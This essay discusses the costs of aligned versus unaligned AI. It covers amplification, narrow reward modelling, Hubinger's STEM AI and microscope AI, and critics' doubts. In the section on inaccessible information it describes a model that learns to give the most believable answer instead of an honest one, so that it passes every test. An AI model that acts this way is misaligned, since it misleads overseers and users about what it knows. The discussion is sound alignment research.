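The difference mostly disappears if the unaligned specialists would also have started from a broad base model. Most of the 400 million is then spent either way, and alignment adds only the cost of running amplification and teaching the model unusual subquestions. A Go program doesn't need a broad assistant either. The premise fails most clearly for a small system that someone would otherwise have trained from scratch on an open-ended subject, such as a transport planner trained only on a city's own traffic records.

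The developer may also need the broad system after training is over. Laws and prices change, and a specialist will meet cases that its training didn't cover. Hubinger describes a proposal called narrow reward modelling, in which developers train an agent for one domain from human feedback and also train it to halt when a situation looks too unfamiliar. A company could send those cases to the broad system. If 2 per cent of questions went there and each cost 20 times as much as a specialist's answer, the average cost per question would be

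1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4

times the specialist's own. An unaligned specialist might simply guess, which would be cheaper until a guess went badly wrong.

### STEM AI and microscope AI

Hubinger analyses two proposed designs that give up resemblance to unaligned systems for the sake of safety. In one, STEM AI, developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything else. The model never learns about people, so it should be much less able to trick them.

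A STEM AI is a narrow system in the strictest sense. Its safety comes from having no concept of a user, whereas intent alignment requires a system to learn what its user wants, as the painter did. A STEM AI might design a paint, but people would have to decide whether and where to apply it, and notice any danger that the model's account of the chemistry left out.

A narrow system could still be very valuable. Hubinger suggests that solving problems such as protein folding could bring larger economic benefits than any other use of advanced AI. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than a human, and that nobody knows how much harder science is. He thought it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed entirely for science and engineering, would beat humans badly at both. If so, a system could lack most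 human knowledge and still be competitive in its own field.

But developers couldn't make a STEM AI by fine-tuning an ordinary language model, because that model would already have learned about people from its training text. They would have to train a new model on carefully chosen data, and so give up the cheapest way to build a strong specialist. Many technical problems also require knowledge about people. A drug designer, for example, needs to know how many pills a day patients will remember to take.

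Hubinger raises two further objections. First, a model that considers only scientific problems might still design another model that considers everything else. Second, because a STEM AI can't reason about people, it can't help align other AI systems with them. Its discoveries might make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. Developers could try to direct it towards technologies that help with alignment, but Hubinger is unsure how far that would work.

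In microscope AI, developers train a model to predict some body of data, study its internal workings to learn what it has discovered, and then make decisions themselves. For example, a model trained on hospital records might have learned that two drugs are dangerous together. Researchers would find the pattern inside the network, test it and tell doctors, without ever asking the model what to prescribe. The model could have training data and knowledge as broad as a general system's, but with narrower permissions than almost any product.

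Microscope AI would leave decisions to people, so the cost of their time would limit its uses. Suppose an expert's time costs 100 dollars an hour. Ten major investment decisions a year, at 200 hours each, would cost 200,000 dollars, a small expense for a large company. A million loan applications, at 15 minutes each, would cost 25 million dollars. Hubinger therefore thinks microscope AI could be competitive if people mainly want advanced AI for a small number of important decisions. He also thinks some customers might pay more to deal with a human. He doesn't think microscope AI would help with large numbers of small decisions or with controlling robots.

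A good predictive model may also need to plan. To predict a chess master's next move, for example, a model may have to work out which moves are good. Hubinger expects that any model able to answer questions like "what is the best action for this agent?" will implicitly do some kind of search. Developers would then have to block such questions or find a way to make the search safe. They would also need tools that can efficiently extract what a large network has learned.

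A company could use either design for tasks where the design's limits don't matter. But if a rival used an ordinary agent for the other tasks, the company would still have to lose that business or build an agent too. Christiano's approach is meant to avoid that choice.

### Doubts about whether amplification can compete

Critics have questioned whether an aligned version of every technique exists. In an online discussion of the method, one asked about creative insight. People sometimes think about a problem for years before an answer suddenly occurs to them. They can't describe the steps that produced it, so H can't split the work into subquestions. Translation raises the same difficulty. The critic concluded that amplification could be aligned if it broke tasks into small enough pieces, or could match the best performance if it didn't, but couldn't do both.

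Christiano replied that he is trying to compete with particular training techniques, especially reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Copying skills from people raises separate problems that he doesn't expect to solve in the same way. He argued that if a reinforcement learner can discover how to be creative, amplification should be able to as well, because both can search for good ideas and learn from what they find.

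For example, suppose H is searching for the right sequence of 20 yes-or-no choices. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences, which may be too many to try. Developers could first train a model to make the last ten choices well, whatever the first ten were. There are only 1,024 ways to make those last ten choices from any one starting point. H then only has to try the 1,024 possible beginnings and ask the model to complete each one. Distillation turns the results into a model that handles all 20 choices, and that model can help with a search over 30.

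This requires a pattern that the model can learn. Good early choices would look no different from bad ones if the sequence were random, like the combination to a safe. Christiano also acknowledged that the hard part is searching this way without introducing harmful optimisation. An amplified system that searched for whatever scored highest would have the same weakness as the benchmark.

He later described a more general obstacle, which he calls inaccessible information. Developers can train a model to predict what a woman named Alice will say, because they can compare its predictions with what she says. The model may learn a lot about what she is thinking, since that helps it predict her words. But nobody can check an answer to "Is Alice actually happy?" in the same way. If developers reward answers that seem plausible and consistent, the model may learn to give the answer that people will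 find most believable. Such a model could pass every test the developers have, and telling people what they want to hear might be easier to learn than honestly explaining what it knows about Alice.

This affects competition because an unaligned system can use everything it knows, while an aligned system can use its knowledge to pursue its user's interests only as far as its training makes it do so. Christiano compared the aligned system to a company that makes every decision by running quick tests on things that are easy to measure. The company would neglect whatever it couldn't test, so its software would become impossible to maintain and it would use up its customers' goodwill. He concluded that amplification alone probably couldn't solve alignment at every level of ability, although at the time he still considered it by far the best concrete strategy to develop further.

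The problem would be worse for some kinds of work than others. Developers can check most of what matters about a program repair by running tests, but to check how a system manages a company, they would need to know whether employees are hiding problems and whether the way it made this year's profits will damage the company's reputation. Aligned systems might therefore match unaligned ones on narrow jobs with clear results and do worse on broad ones. In that case, developers who insisted on alignment would build narrower systems than their competitors, and the first premise of the independence argument would fail.

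Estimates of the overall gap differ widely. Christiano wrote in 2017 that there was a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50 per cent, that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless agents as good as the best that one common kind of reinforcement learning can produce. In a later discussion, another commenter estimated the chance that OpenAI could build a highly capable system using a version of amplification that relies only on safe supervised learning. He put it at 5 per cent if OpenAI had twice the time it would need without that restriction, and at 30 per cent if it had ten times as long. He reasoned that a search restricted to methods people can trust will usually find something worse than an unrestricted one. All these figures are personal guesses, and the two people were estimating somewhat different things.

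Another suggestion was to aim first for an aligned system that isn't competitive. If even that proved impossible, researchers would know that a competitive one was impossible too. Christiano was willing to allow some slowdown but didn't want to drop the competitiveness requirement altogether. Without it, a fast, accurate imitation of a human might count as a solution, and he expected the difficulties of that approach to have little in common with those of modern machine learning.

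### What developers build in 2026

Nobody can directly observe the unaligned counterpart of an aligned system, because companies already train their products to refuse harmful requests and follow instructions. But these products show how broad a system developers choose to build when competing for customers.

In late 2026, the best-known AI companies mainly sell general models, usually in several sizes. The largest handles the hardest work, and the smaller ones cost less to run. The smaller models make more mistakes, but they are still general, and people use them for law, cooking and programming. Nvidia's two Nemotron models, for example, differ greatly in size but are both general.

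Companies also offer versions of their models for particular fields, such as programming and computer security. A version trained further on security problems may be a specialist. But if a company only gives approved security firms its general model with fewer refusals, the model is still as general as before.

Current systems only partly match Christiano's forecast of many narrower systems. Developers train many systems, but the strongest are broad, and many of the narrower ones are derived from general models. Companies care about the cost of running their models, as his argument from model capacity suggests, but they often reduce it by making a general model smaller or using only some of its parameters at a time, instead of confining it to one subject. He didn't say when the change would happen, so the forecast could still come true.

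An aligned system that looked like today's products would be a family of models, with one or more broad models at the centre and cheaper or more specialised versions around them. This arrangement suits amplification fairly well, because the expensive part of the method is a broad assistant and developers already build broad models for commercial reasons. They would still have to train those models on subquestions that customers never ask, and find an overseer able to judge the answers.
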